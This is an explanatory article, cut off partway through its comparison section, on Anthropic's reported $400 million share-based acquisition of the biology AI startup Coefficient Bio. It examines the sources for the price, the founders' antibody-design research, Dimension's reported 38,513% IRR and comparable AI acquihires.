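# Anthropic's $400 million all-stock purchase of Coefficient Bio: the price, the payment in shares and the IPO that followed

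## What did Anthropic buy, and how is the price known?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup that worked on artificial intelligence for biology and drug development. The reported price was just over $400 million, which Anthropic paid in its own shares. Coefficient was then about eight months old, with fewer than ten employees, no public product and a website that didn't describe its technology. Neither company announced the purchase. The public learned of it on 2 April from a news report with one anonymous source. Nearly everything outsiders know about the price comes from that report and a letter that leaked a day later.

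People in the technology business call it an acquihire when one company buys another mainly to employ its staff, with any software adding little to the price. The label fits Coefficient reasonably well. It was developing some technology, but it had no product that Anthropic could have kept selling, and its team went straight into an existing group at Anthropic.

The purchase was also an all-stock deal, meaning the sellers received Anthropic shares and no cash. The $400 million is a headline price, the total dollar figure the press reports for a deal regardless of how or when the buyer pays. Someone calculated it by multiplying the number of shares Anthropic gave the sellers by a price per share.

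### Anthropic in April 2026

Anthropic was still a private company at the time, so its shares had no daily market price. The closest substitute was the valuation from its latest funding round. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors led by Coatue, an American investment firm, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. GIC (2026) gave the valuation as $380 billion post-money.

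A post-money valuation is the price per share in a funding round multiplied by all the company's shares, including those issued in the round. The investors' $30 billion bought 30/380 of Anthropic, just under 8%, which valued the company at $350 billion before their money was added. The calculation applies the price they paid to every share, including ordinary staff shares that lack the investors' protections, although nobody paid or offered $380 billion for the whole company. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales expressed as a yearly rate) had reached $14 billion by the time of the round, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), after three years of more than tenfold annual growth.

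When a company pays with new shares, existing holders keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. If Anthropic valued its shares at the February price, it added $400 million of new shares to $380 billion of old ones, and the sellers of Coefficient received 0.4/380.4 of Anthropic, or about 0.105%. A shareholder with 1% beforehand would have had 0.99895% afterwards. *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* both give a dilution of roughly 0.1%. Both figures assume that the February price applied to the deal, which nobody involved has confirmed.

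JBizNews' *Anthropic Acquires Stealth Startup Coefficient Bio For $400 Million* reported the purchase alongside talk that Anthropic might hold an initial public offering (IPO) as early as October. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange at a publicly visible price. To hold an IPO in the United States, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main part of the filing is the prospectus, the disclosure document investors use to decide whether to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October, with Nasdaq as the intended exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the number of shares on offer and their price blank. On its cover, Anthropic noted that before the offering "there has been no public market for our Class A common stock."

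### Coefficient Bio and its half-owner

The reports name different people as Coefficient's founders, four in all. Aris Theologis, the chief executive, had been chief business officer at Evozyne, a protein-design company, and a vice president at Paragon Biosciences, which builds and invests in life science companies. Joyce Hong had spent nearly five years as a principal at the drug developer Roivant Sciences, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Nathan Frey, the chief technology officer, and Samuel Stanton were machine learning researchers.

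Both researchers came from Prescient Design, a unit of the drugmaker Genentech, part of the Swiss group Roche, that uses machine learning to design molecules. Frey and Stanton both list June 2022 as their starting month on their Genentech profile pages. Frey came from a postdoc at MIT, and Stanton was finishing a doctorate at New York University. TechInformed picks out one of their joint papers, on designing proteins by guided discrete diffusion, which appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In that method, a model learns to restore scrambled sequences step by step, and the designer steers the steps toward a desired property. Frey also led a multidisciplinary group at Prescient and set up its collaboration with the chipmaker Nvidia. Buntz notes that Frey won an outstanding paper award in 2024 at ICLR, another major conference in the field, for work on generating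 candidate proteins. Stanton had worked on Cortex, a modular system for building drug discovery models, and on an open-source software library for biological research.

It is harder to establish what they were building. Coefficient operated in stealth, meaning without publicity, and its LinkedIn overview read only "Building for the future." *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo, 2026) described a platform that used AI to plan drug research and development, manage regulatory strategy for clinical work and identify new drug opportunities. *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (Newcomer, 2026) instead described AI models for biological research and an ambition to reach "artificial superintelligence for science."

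These descriptions do not quite match. Research plans and regulatory strategy are written work, which a general language model can attempt with the right tools and documents. Frey and Stanton were known for models that learn from protein sequences. Coefficient may well have been doing both, but it never gave a public demonstration. Later accounts also described the platform as further along. Muppidi and Palazzolo had written that the company "was developing" it, while Buntz and The Next Web later wrote that Coefficient "had built" it. Neither of these later accounts mentions a customer. In a public recruiting post in January, Stanton wrote about ushering "biopharma into the Intelligence Age."

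Dimension, a New York venture capital firm, owned half of Coefficient Bio. According to The Next Web, Adam Goulburn, Zavain Dar and Nan Li, former partners at Lux Capital and Obvious Ventures, founded Dimension in 2023. It invests in companies that combine technology and the life sciences. Half is a large stake for a venture investor, who more commonly holds about a fifth after a startup's first round. If the sellers divided the payment in proportion to their holdings, Dimension received about $200 million in Anthropic shares, based on the headline price.

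Coefficient's staff joined Anthropic's health care and life sciences group under Eric Kauderer-Abrams. Anthropic had already launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 and Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) counts Coefficient as Anthropic's third purchase in six months, after the developer of Bun, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs, and the task automation startup Vercept.

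### Where the $400 million figure comes from

The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology business, published the first report at 5:03 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 2 April. In it, Muppidi and Palazzolo put the price at "roughly $400 million", citing one person with knowledge of the deal. The same person supplied the headcount and said where the team was going. Readers cannot tell who this person was, how close they were to the terms, or why they talked.

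On Friday Eric Newcomer, a journalist who runs a newsletter on startups and venture capital, reported that the price was just over $400 million in stock. He took the figure from a letter that Dimension had sent to its limited partners, which he had obtained.

Limited partners are the investors in a venture fund, typically pension funds, university endowments, foundations and wealthy families. They commit a fixed sum for about ten years and let the firm choose the companies. They rely on the firm for information, which comes in regular reports estimating the value of each holding, annual accounts, and occasional letters about notable events. A sale is one of the most important events for them, because the fund usually needs a sale or a public listing to turn an estimated value into something it can pay out.

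Dimension's letter to its investors is much stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. Dimension owned half of Coefficient, so it would have known the terms first-hand, and American securities law forbids fund managers to mislead their investors. If Dimension had invented the sale or doubled the price, it would also have had to reconcile that with its next annual accounts. Anthropic therefore very likely did buy Coefficient and pay in shares, and Dimension very likely had a defensible basis for its total.

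A dollar total for private shares is the number of shares multiplied by a reference price, the price per share that buyer and seller agree to use. Press accounts of the letter give neither number, so they don't show how the total was calculated. If both sides settled on the February price, the total is the value they agreed on. If Dimension applied a later, higher price of its own, the total reflects Dimension's valuation of what it held. The accounts also leave out any conditions attached to the shares. Founders in an acquihire often have to earn part of their shares by staying with the buyer for some years, and headline prices sometimes include new share grants to staff, which are closer to future salary than to a price for the company.

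Dimension also had a motive to choose the most flattering figure it could honestly give. The Next Web reported that it was raising a third fund of $700 million, and its letter to existing investors was partly an advertisement to the people most likely to invest again. The letter credited the Coefficient investment with a yearly return of 38,513%. Dimension's motive is a reason to ask how it arrived at $400 million, but little reason to think the number is false.

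The two reports give matching figures, one based on a conversation and the other on a document, but they may not be independent. If The Information's source worked at Dimension, or was a limited partner who had the letter, both reports come from a single statement. If the source came from Anthropic's side, the match is much stronger evidence for the price. Neither article shows which is the case.

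The other evidence for the price is weaker than it looks. Sources close to the transaction confirmed to TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the deal had closed, but according to TechInformed they declined to comment on the amount. Fierce Biotech also cites PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies and their deals, which lists a $400 million transaction for Coefficient. But PitchBook draws on press reports as well as on companies and investors, and Fierce Biotech checked the entry after the story had broken, so the figure may have been copied from press coverage.

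The only source for the form of payment is Newcomer, which used the words "in stock" in its account of the letter. Other outlets changed this to "all-stock," which is the natural reading, though "in stock" could also describe a deal that included a little cash.

Anthropic and Dimension both declined to comment to Newcomer. Fierce Biotech had received no reply from Anthropic or Coefficient by the time it published, and BioSpace's email to the startup bounced, according to *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Anthropic had announced its purchases of Bun and Vercept, so its silence here was unusual. In September 2026, after Reuters reported that Anthropic had set up a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026) repeated the April figure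 of $400 million in stock. No public confirmation of that price by Anthropic, Dimension or any of the founders has come to light. A prospectus has to cover purchases that are material to the company, but at a thousandth of Anthropic's February valuation, this one could easily be too small to qualify.

### Where the reports disagree

Newcomer wrote on 3 April that Coefficient had been "formally" founded only eight months earlier, which suggests early August 2025. Muppidi and Palazzolo wrote "last fall," and JBizNews gives September. Newcomer may be dating the company's registration and the others the start of work, since founders often register a company some weeks before they leave their jobs, but this is a guess. Frey's Bluesky profile reads "CTO & Co-Founder at Coefficient Bio" but gives no starting date.

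The two headcounts are compatible, since PitchBook's six is fewer than ten. The Next Web's claim that nearly all the staff were former Genentech researchers is more doubtful. Theologis and Hong came from other companies, so if the six included all four founders, at most four of them could have come from Genentech. Buntz wrote "most of them," which could be right.

Sources disagree about where Frey worked before Coefficient. Fierce Biotech reports that Frey was a principal scientist at Biogen until September 2025, but Frey's own profiles point to Genentech. Frey's GitHub profile gives the previous job as principal machine learning scientist and group leader at Prescient Design, which is part of Genentech, and also lists a postdoctoral post at MIT. A version of Frey's personal website that leaves out Coefficient gives Prescient as the current job. Neither mentions Biogen, which is almost certainly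 a mistake for Genentech. The September date may still be right, and it would fit the reports of an autumn start.

The deal had probably closed, meaning that ownership had been transferred, by the first days of April. TechCrunch's sources said it had closed, and Newcomer wrote about the purchase in the past tense. BioSpace reported that it was unclear when the companies planned to close, but the same article noted that Stanton's LinkedIn profile already showed a full-time post on Anthropic's technical staff. That was the closest any founder came to confirming the purchase in public. The date on which the two sides agreed their terms is unknown, so it is also unclear how old the February share price was at that point.

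## What could make fewer than ten people worth $400 million?

Buyers usually value a company by comparing its sales with those of similar companies. If listed software firms trade at ten times their yearly revenue, a similar private firm with $40 million of revenue is worth about $400 million. Coefficient Bio had no disclosed revenue and, as The Next Web noted, none of the usual signs of commercial traction, so this method can't explain its price.

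Discounted cash flow analysis instead values a business by forecasting the cash it will produce each year, dividing each amount by (1 + r)^t, and adding up the results. Here r is the yearly return investors demand, and t is the number of years until the cash arrives. Drug companies value single drugs this way because the record of past clinical trials shows roughly how often a drug at a given stage reaches the market. Coefficient had disclosed neither a drug candidate nor a business plan, so an outsider would have to guess every input.

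If Coefficient Bio had been certain to become a $5 billion business in eight years, and investors wanted a 15% annual return, it would have been worth $1.63 billion at the time of the sale. With a 25% chance of success, it would have been worth $409 million, and with a 5% chance, $82 million. Nobody had the evidence to tell whether the chance was 5% or 25%, so this method can support almost any price.

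Rougher comparisons are still possible with what the same people would have cost to hire, what investors were paying for similar young companies, and how much the team would have to add to Anthropic's business to repay the price.

### Hiring the same people one at a time

The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* names talent as the likely attraction. The price works out to $44 million per employee if there were nine, the most that "fewer than ten" allows, or $67 million if there were six, as PitchBook counts. If the sellers split the payment by ownership, half would have gone to Dimension, leaving the staff an average of $22 million to $33 million each.

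These sums are large even for AI, but some researchers have received more. In the summer of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, started a bidding contest for AI staff. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Deitke had co-founded Vercept, the startup that Anthropic bought shortly before Coefficient. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's group for large AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate.

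Comparing the deal with offers like Pang's makes it look better than it should. Two packages the size of Pang's would have used up the whole $400 million, while Anthropic seems to have got six to nine people for that amount. But newspapers reported those offers because they were extreme, and they went to people with experience of general AI models, which Meta was desperate for. Stock pay at OpenAI is a more ordinary yardstick. It averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, nine people would cost $54 million over four years.

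A reasonable estimate for Coefficient falls in between. If Anthropic had offered the four founders $50 million each over four years, and five colleagues $1.5 million each per year, the total would have been $230 million. To reach $400 million with the colleagues' pay unchanged, each founder would have needed about $92 million.

Pay also comes with conditions that a purchase price may lack. An employer pays out a four-year package gradually and stops if the employee leaves. Half the price went to Dimension, an investor whose partners weren't joining Anthropic, and Anthropic still had to pay its new staff salaries. Anthropic also had other candidates with similar backgrounds to choose from. Buntz reports that Genentech cut at least 489 jobs in 2025 and describes a wider exodus of its computational biologists to AI startups.

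Hiring the founders directly should therefore have been much cheaper, provided they were willing to come. They had reasons to refuse, since leaving would have meant giving up their own shares and risking a dispute with an investor who owned half the company. By buying the company, Anthropic got the whole team and its code at once, with Dimension's consent. Part of the $400 million paid for that, but the $170 million gap between the price and the estimate above seems a lot for it.

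### What the founders had published

Whether Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton could command a star's pay depends partly on their work at Genentech's Prescient Design. Their main laboratory results concern antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to bind foreign molecules. Many modern drugs are antibodies. Like every protein, an antibody is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of L amino acids has 20^L possible sequences. At a minimum, living cells must be able to produce a useful design, which biologists call expression, and the design must bind its target.

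Frey's prize-winning paper deals with an awkward feature of this search, which is that there are no small steps between one amino acid and another. Frey, Berenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Protein Discovery with Discrete Walk-Jump Sampling*, got around this by blurring the sequences. They wrote each known antibody as a grid of zeros and ones, x, and added random noise to get a blurred version, y. One neural network then learned which blurred grids resemble those of real antibodies. To make a new design, the program "walks" among the blurred grids in small random steps that favor the realistic ones. It then "jumps" back to a clean sequence with a second network that estimates

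x̂ = y + σ²∇log p(y)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p(y) is the probability of a blurred grid, and ∇ marks the direction in which log p(y) rises fastest. The method needs only one noise level, while the diffusion models of the time needed many, so it is faster and easier to train.

The laboratory results were good. Genentech's scientists produced 270 of about 277 designed antibodies, or 97%, compared with 42% of those designed by a more conventional model of the same family. They then redesigned one loop of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that binds a protein called HER2. Of these designs, 70% still bound HER2, although a computer classifier had predicted 96%. For two other new methods, the rates on the same task were 25% and 22%, and the lower figure rose to 57% after that method's designers filtered out poor candidates.

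The method with 25% was Stanton and Frey's own guided diffusion method, which they had tested more broadly elsewhere. In *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion*, Gruver, Stanton and colleagues (2023) started from 20 antibodies against four targets and tested 374 designs in three rounds, retraining the model after each one. Expression dropped sharply in the second round because they had set one penalty too low and the model deleted parts of the antibody's frame. In the last round they tested 56 designs. On average 99% expressed, 40% bound their target (roughly 22 designs), and 21% of the binders (about five) bound more tightly than the antibody they came from. They called this validation preliminary.

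A larger study, *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* (Frey, Hötzel and colleagues, 2025), joined several models and a laboratory in a repeating cycle. The models proposed and ranked variants, the laboratory measured the highest-ranked ones, and the measurements went back into the models. Over four rounds the team tested more than 1,800 variants of 11 starting antibodies, and for 10 of the 11 it found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better. This is the strongest evidence that the founders could run such a program in a working drug company, but they had a lot of help. Frey was the first of dozens of authors and Stanton the third, and most of the others did not go to Coefficient.

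One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the HER2 test may be fairly easy. In *Simple computational methods can outperform deep learning*, Chinery, Hummer and colleagues (2024) designed trastuzumab variants with BLOSUM, a decades-old table that scores how readily one amino acid can replace another. After computer filtering, 48% of the BLOSUM designs bound HER2, against 11% to 21% for four deep learning approaches. They did not test Frey's method, and their filter was trained on half a million measured variants, so 48% and 70% are not directly comparable. But Frey's model was itself trained on about 9,000 variants already known to bind. Chinery and colleagues also suggest that redesigning this loop may be an oversimplified problem, since even designs with a shortened loop sometimes worked.

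The other reason is that the field was moving quickly. In June 2025, weeks before Coefficient's founding, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) introduced Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies without starting from an existing one. With at most 20 designs per target, it produced at least one binder for half of 52 targets. This is harder than improving an antibody that already works, as the founders had done in their main laboratory studies. In one of those studies, *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning* (2025), a reader points out that the designs could differ from the original by only 6 amino acids in the first round and 12 in the third. Another reader asks whether better binding would make drugs much more likely to succeed in clinical trials, where they also fail because researchers chose the wrong target or misunderstood the disease.

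Anthropic didn't need to pay for the published methods, because Frey and colleagues had put the walk-jump code, training data and results online. Unpublished work from those years presumably belongs to Genentech. The papers show that Frey and Stanton could repeatedly invent methods and get them working in a laboratory. That puts them among the better researchers in their field, but it doesn't show that they were several times more valuable than others at the same level.

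### What investors paid for young labs

The founders could also have stayed independent and raised money, since investors were then valuing new AI companies very highly. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, five months after its public launch and before it had a product. Safe Superintelligence, with about 20 employees, had reached a $32 billion valuation that April, when it was ten months old. In January 2026, the three-month-old lab Humans&, also with about 20 people, raised $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation.

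Excluding the new cash it raised, Humans& was valued at $4 billion, or about $200 million per employee. Coefficient's price was much lower, at $44 million to $67 million per employee. However, the founders of these labs came from senior posts at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and investors were betting that one of the labs might become another OpenAI. The investors also bought small stakes in preferred shares, which give them priority over the founders if the company is later sold at a low price. An investor with that protection can accept a higher valuation than someone buying the whole company.

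Labs that apply AI to biology are a closer match, though the range is still wide. Xaira Therapeutics launched in 2024 with $1 billion of funding, according to Buntz, but a former chief scientific officer of Genentech ran it and it planned to develop its own drugs. The most useful comparison is Chai Discovery, the company behind Chai-2, whose backers include Dimension. Investors valued Chai Discovery at about $150 million in September 2024, when it was six months old and had just released its first model. In December 2025, after the Chai-2 results came out, they valued it at $1.3 billion.

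Coefficient was about as old as Chai had been when Chai was valued at $150 million, and it had shown less in public. But prices for AI companies had risen a great deal since then, so $400 million would have been a high but not strange valuation for Coefficient in an early 2026 funding round.

No such round is on record. Preqin's *Coefficient Bio, Inc*, an entry in a database of private investments, lists the sale to Anthropic as the company's one notable deal. The entry may not be very reliable, because it says Coefficient served agriculture and the environment, which no other account mentions. The only other clue to what an investor paid for Coefficient is the rate of return that Dimension reported.

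### Taking apart the 38,513%

The 38,513% in the letter that Newcomer obtained is an internal rate of return (IRR), an investment's gain expressed as a yearly compound rate. For a single payment in and a single payment out, the formula is

1 + IRR = (money returned ÷ money invested)^(1 ÷ years held)

An annual rate of 38,513% would multiply an investment by about 386 in a full year (385.13 + 1 = 386.13). Dimension's investment grew by less than that because Dimension held it for less than a year. Catenaa, a small news site, mistook the annual rate for the actual return when it wrote that Dimension had made 38,513% in under a year.

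Rearranging the formula gives the amount Dimension invested. The table assumes that Dimension received half of the $400 million and made its whole investment in one payment.

| Time held | Money returned per dollar invested | Implied investment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $386 | $0.5 million |
| 8 months | $53 | $3.8 million |
| 6 months | $20 | $10.2 million |
| 3 months | $4.40 | $45 million |

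Coefficient was sold eight months after its formal founding. If Dimension invested on the first day, it put in about $4 million and got back about 53 times its money. If it invested two months later, it put in about $10 million and got back about 20 times. Both amounts fit the range Dimension's founders gave BioPharma Dive for investments from their second fund, which was single-digit millions to more than $40 million. Misreading the return figure as a total return would imply that Dimension bought half the company for about $520,000, which is well below that range and wouldn't have paid a team like this for long.

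A short holding period inflates the IRR because the rate is calculated as if the investment kept growing at the same pace for a full year. An investor who doubles $1 million in a year earns an IRR of 100%. Doubling it in a month makes the same $1 million, but the formula compounds the monthly return twelve times, multiplying the money by 2^12, or 4,096, for an IRR of 409,500%. To earn that return over the year, the investor would have to find eleven more investments just as good.

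A fast return raises the IRR in ordinary deals too. DCVC Bio, another life science investor, told Rhode Island's public pension fund that one of its companies, which made insect pheromones for crop protection, had returned six times the money in under two years, an IRR of 400%. Over five years, the same gain would be an IRR of 43%.

DCVC Bio's example also shows why the table is only a guide. DCVC Bio led the company's funding round in February 2021, and the sale closed 17 months later, in July 2022. A single payment that grew sixfold in that time would have an IRR of about 254%, so the reported 400% suggests that some of the money went in later. Venture firms often invest in new companies in stages like this, and Dimension may have done so as well. If Dimension had put in $3 million at the founding and another $15 million two months before the sale, its IRR would still be about 38,500%,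 but it would have made 11 times its total investment of $18 million instead of 53 times its money.

Fees reduce what Dimension's investors receive. Menlo Ventures (2025) explained in a presentation to Washington State's investment board that its gross figures don't deduct management fees or carried interest, the venture firm's own share of the profit. Rates of return on single deals are almost always gross, though it isn't public whether Dimension's 38,513% is. That rate also depends on the value Dimension put on its Anthropic shares, since it had received no cash.

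Still, a return of 11 to 53 times the money in under a year is remarkable, and it probably helped Dimension's fundraising. Fidler (2026) reported in *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI's 'rapid ascent'* that the firm closed its third fund at $800 million in July 2026. That was $100 million more than The Next Web had said the firm was seeking.

The calculation also gives a rough starting value for Coefficient. If half of it cost about $4 million, the whole company was worth about $8 million in August 2025. If half cost $10 million, it was worth about $20 million. Either way, Anthropic paid at least 20 times as much within eight months. The early figure probably understates what the company could have fetched, because a firm that helps set up a company often gets its stake cheaply in return for recruiting staff and taking the first risk, and the founders may not have looked for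 other offers. But unless Coefficient made great progress that it never disclosed, most of the increase must have come from what the team was worth to Anthropic in particular.

### What the team could be worth to Anthropic

Anthropic had a large business that the team could join. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs its life sciences work, told Fierce Biotech in January 2026 that health care and life sciences were among the company's largest strategic bets. BioSpace reported that several big drugmakers, including Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie, were already using Claude. A small improvement in what Anthropic could sell them might be worth more than Coefficient could have earned alone.

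The increase in sales needed to justify the price depends on how investors value those sales. In the February funding round, they valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 27 times its yearly revenue of $14 billion. If they valued new life science revenue the same way, an extra $15 million a year would have added about $400 million to Anthropic's value. Three drugmakers could provide that by each spending $5 million more a year on Claude. If life science customers made up 2% of Anthropic's revenue, or $280 million a year, the team would have repaid its price by increasing that revenue by a little over 5%.

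The required gain soon looked even smaller beside the whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's yearly revenue rate reached $47 billion in May, after rising by an average of about $15 million an hour since February. In late May investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, or about 21 times revenue. At that multiple, the purchase had to add $19 million in yearly sales to justify its $400 million price.

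But a multiple of 27 makes the purchase look very easy to justify. Investors paid that multiple because they expected Anthropic's revenue to grow many times over, and an extra $15 million a year that never grew would be worth far less. A stricter test is whether the team could earn back its price in profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If the extra sales earned the same margin and lasted five years, and the purchase had to return 12% a year, Anthropic would need about $1 billion of extra sales each year to recover the $400 million. That is roughly 1.5% of its total revenue at the third-quarter pace, and nearly 70 times the $15 million from the other method.

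The stricter test is probably too harsh. Anthropic has to pay for training its models and running its offices whether or not a drugmaker signs up, so an extra sale should earn more than the average margin. At a 30% margin, the requirement falls to about $370 million a year.

Drug companies spend on that scale. BioSpace reported that Eli Lilly had committed up to $2.75 billion to an expanded AI deal the week before the purchase, and The Next Web describes a five-year, $1 billion partnership between Lilly and Nvidia. In this industry, though, "up to" usually means that most of the money is paid only if drugs succeed years later. Such payments are also often for drug candidates, while Anthropic mainly sold access to a model.

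All these calculations count only sales that Anthropic would not have made without Coefficient's team. Those sales are the hardest part to estimate because Claude was improving quickly anyway, Anthropic already had a life sciences group, and it could have hired other biologists. If the team brought $370 million of yearly sales forward by six months, Anthropic would gain about $185 million in sales, far too little to repay $400 million at a 30% margin. The gain could be many times the price if the team made Claude useful for a kind of work that drug companies would otherwise have given to a competitor.

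### The case that Anthropic overpaid

A critic of the deal could point out that Coefficient had no product, no revenue and, as far as anyone has reported, no other bidder. The lack of another bidder matters most. When two informed buyers compete, the price can't rise far above what the loser thought the company was worth. Without a competitor, Anthropic only had to beat the founders' next best option, which was to stay independent and raise money. The founders' published methods were free, Dimension had bought in at a small fraction of the price, and hiring comparable people should have cost perhaps half as much. The Next Web concluded that the price seemed to reflect what Anthropic thought it could build with the right researchers more than what Coefficient had already built.

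Defenders of the price would reply that staying independent was a very good option for Coefficient in early 2026. If investors would have valued the company at several hundred million dollars in a funding round, Anthropic had to offer something similar even if no other buyer was bidding. A competing bid could also have existed without leaking, since the purchase stayed secret until after it closed. And a company growing as quickly as Anthropic may lose more by waiting a year to assemble a team than by paying too much for one.

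Some commentators went further and argued that the price hardly mattered. Catenaa called it financially immaterial because it was about 0.1% of Anthropic's value. This is the weakest defense of the price because it would justify any purchase of that size, good or bad. If the team was worth only $100 million, the shareholders would still be $300 million worse off.

The argument about funding rounds is better, but it depends on an offer nobody has reported. Of the comparisons here, only the gain to Anthropic's own business could make the team worth well over $400 million, and outsiders had no way to measure that gain in April 2026.

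## How does the price compare with other acquihires?

The usual measure for comparing acquihires is the price per head, which is the headline price divided by the number of staff who move to the buyer. mHealthSpot's *Anthropic buys AI biotech startup Coefficient Bio for $400 million* puts the team at around 10, or about $40 million each. PitchBook counts six, or about $67 million each. Neither company has said who moved, so any comparison has to include both figures.

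The table lists eight deals from 2025 and 2026, then three older ones. A dash means that the accounts discussed below give no figure.

| Date | Buyer and target | Headline price | Staff who moved | Price per head | Payment | What came besides staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Stainless | Over $300 million (during talks) | — | — | — | Developer tools that rivals used |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Coefficient Bio | Just over $400 million | 6 to about 10 | $40–67 million | Shares | Unreleased software |
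| Apr 2026 | OpenAI, TBPN | "Low hundreds of millions" | 11 | About $18–27 million | — | A talk show and its audience |
| Jan 2026 | OpenAI, Torch | About $100 million | 4 or more | About $25 million or less | Shares, perhaps some cash | A health records app |
| Dec 2025 | Meta, Manus | $2–2.5 billion | — | — | — | An AI agent and its users |
| Sep 2025 | OpenAI, Statsig | $1.1 billion | — | — | Shares | Testing software and its customers |
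| Jul 2025 | Google, Windsurf's leaders | $2.4 billion | About 40 | $60 million | License fee and pay packages | A nonexclusive license |
| May 2025 | OpenAI, io | Nearly $6.5 billion | About 55 | $118 million | Shares | Early hardware work, Jony Ive's designs |
| Aug 2024 | Google, Character.AI's founders | $2.7 billion | — | — | Fee | A license |
| Mar 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection's staff | About $650 million | — | — | Fee | Use of its models |
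| Jan 2014 | Google, DeepMind | $400 million to over $500 million | 50 or more | About $10 million or less | — | Research, but no product |

The price of Statsig comes from OpenAI, and the price of Torch comes from one of its co-founders. Most of the other prices come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The closest matches

Orchestra Bio, which OpenAI bought in October 2026, did the work most similar to Coefficient's. It built AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to help drugmakers monitor studies, track development schedules and spot likely delays. That is close to the planning and regulatory work that Muppidi and Palazzolo described at Coefficient. OpenAI planned to fold the team and its technology into Rosalind, its set of models and tools for life scientists. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms, according to *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*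 (Mills, 2026), so the price can't be compared with Coefficient's.

Torch is the next best match, and its price has been reported. In January 2026, OpenAI bought the one-year-old startup, whose app gathered a person's medical records, scans and fitness data in one place. Mandaro's *OpenAI Agrees to Buy AI Healthcare App For About $100 Million* cited one person with direct knowledge, who said that OpenAI was paying in equity. One of Torch's co-founders later publicly gave the price as "$100m+," according to HTN's *OpenAI acquires health data company, Torch, for $100 million* (2026), but nobody from Coefficient has publicly given a figure for its sale.

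Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI acquires healthcare startup Torch to build out ChatGPT Health* names four people who were joining OpenAI, which puts the $100 million price at $25 million per person. More people may have joined, because the article introduces the four names with "including." Aoun, the co-founder whom HTN quotes, isn't one of the four. If Aoun joined too, at least five people moved and the price was at most $20 million per person. If Aoun didn't, some of the $100 million probably went to an owner who never worked for OpenAI, much as half of Coefficient's price went to Dimension.

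The form of payment is also in some doubt. *OpenAI Acquires Torch for $100M to Expand Healthcare AI* (Miller, 2026) gives the same total in equity, but adds that some reports put the cash portion at roughly $60 million, with further equity for staff who stayed and met targets. Miller doesn't name these reports, and Mandaro's source mentioned only equity, so payment in shares is more likely.

Coefficient cost about four times as much as Torch in total, and 1.6 to 2.7 times as much per person if four people moved from Torch. Some of that gap is easy to understand, because engineers who can combine medical records are probably easier to find than researchers who have designed working antibodies. But Torch had an app that customers could use, while Coefficient had shown nothing.

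OpenAI's purchase of io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple design chief Jony Ive, was much more expensive. Io was about a year old and had no product on sale when OpenAI agreed to buy it in May 2025. *OpenAI to Acquire Io, Plans Consumer AI Hardware Push* (Waters, 2025) puts the price at nearly $6.5 billion in stock for a team of approximately 55 people, or about $118 million per person. OpenAI already owned 23% of io, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive’s AI Hardware Startup in $6.5 Billion Deal*, so it paid only about $5 billion in new shares, or $91 million per person. The higher figure is the fairer comparison with Coefficient because it values the whole company.

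Neither figure is a good measure of what an io engineer was worth. Engadget's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive's design startup for $6.5 billion* lists three of Ive's co-founders and about 50 others as future OpenAI employees. It doesn't list Ive, although he was to take charge of design across OpenAI. A large part of the price must have been for Ive, the most famous product designer alive, but the calculation divides the whole price among 55 other people. Frey and Stanton were respected in their field, but they had no comparable record of products that sold.

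### Purchases of a working business

In four of the other recent deals, the buyer got a business that already had customers, users or an audience. The clearest case is Statsig, whose software helps developers test new features on some of their users before releasing them to everyone. Its users included staff at Eventbrite, SoundCloud and OpenAI. OpenAI said it would pay $1.1 billion in stock, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Buy Product Testing Startup Statsig for $1.1 Billion* (2025). Verdict adds that Statsig would continue to operate independently out of its Seattle office, which suggests that OpenAI wanted the business as well as the people.

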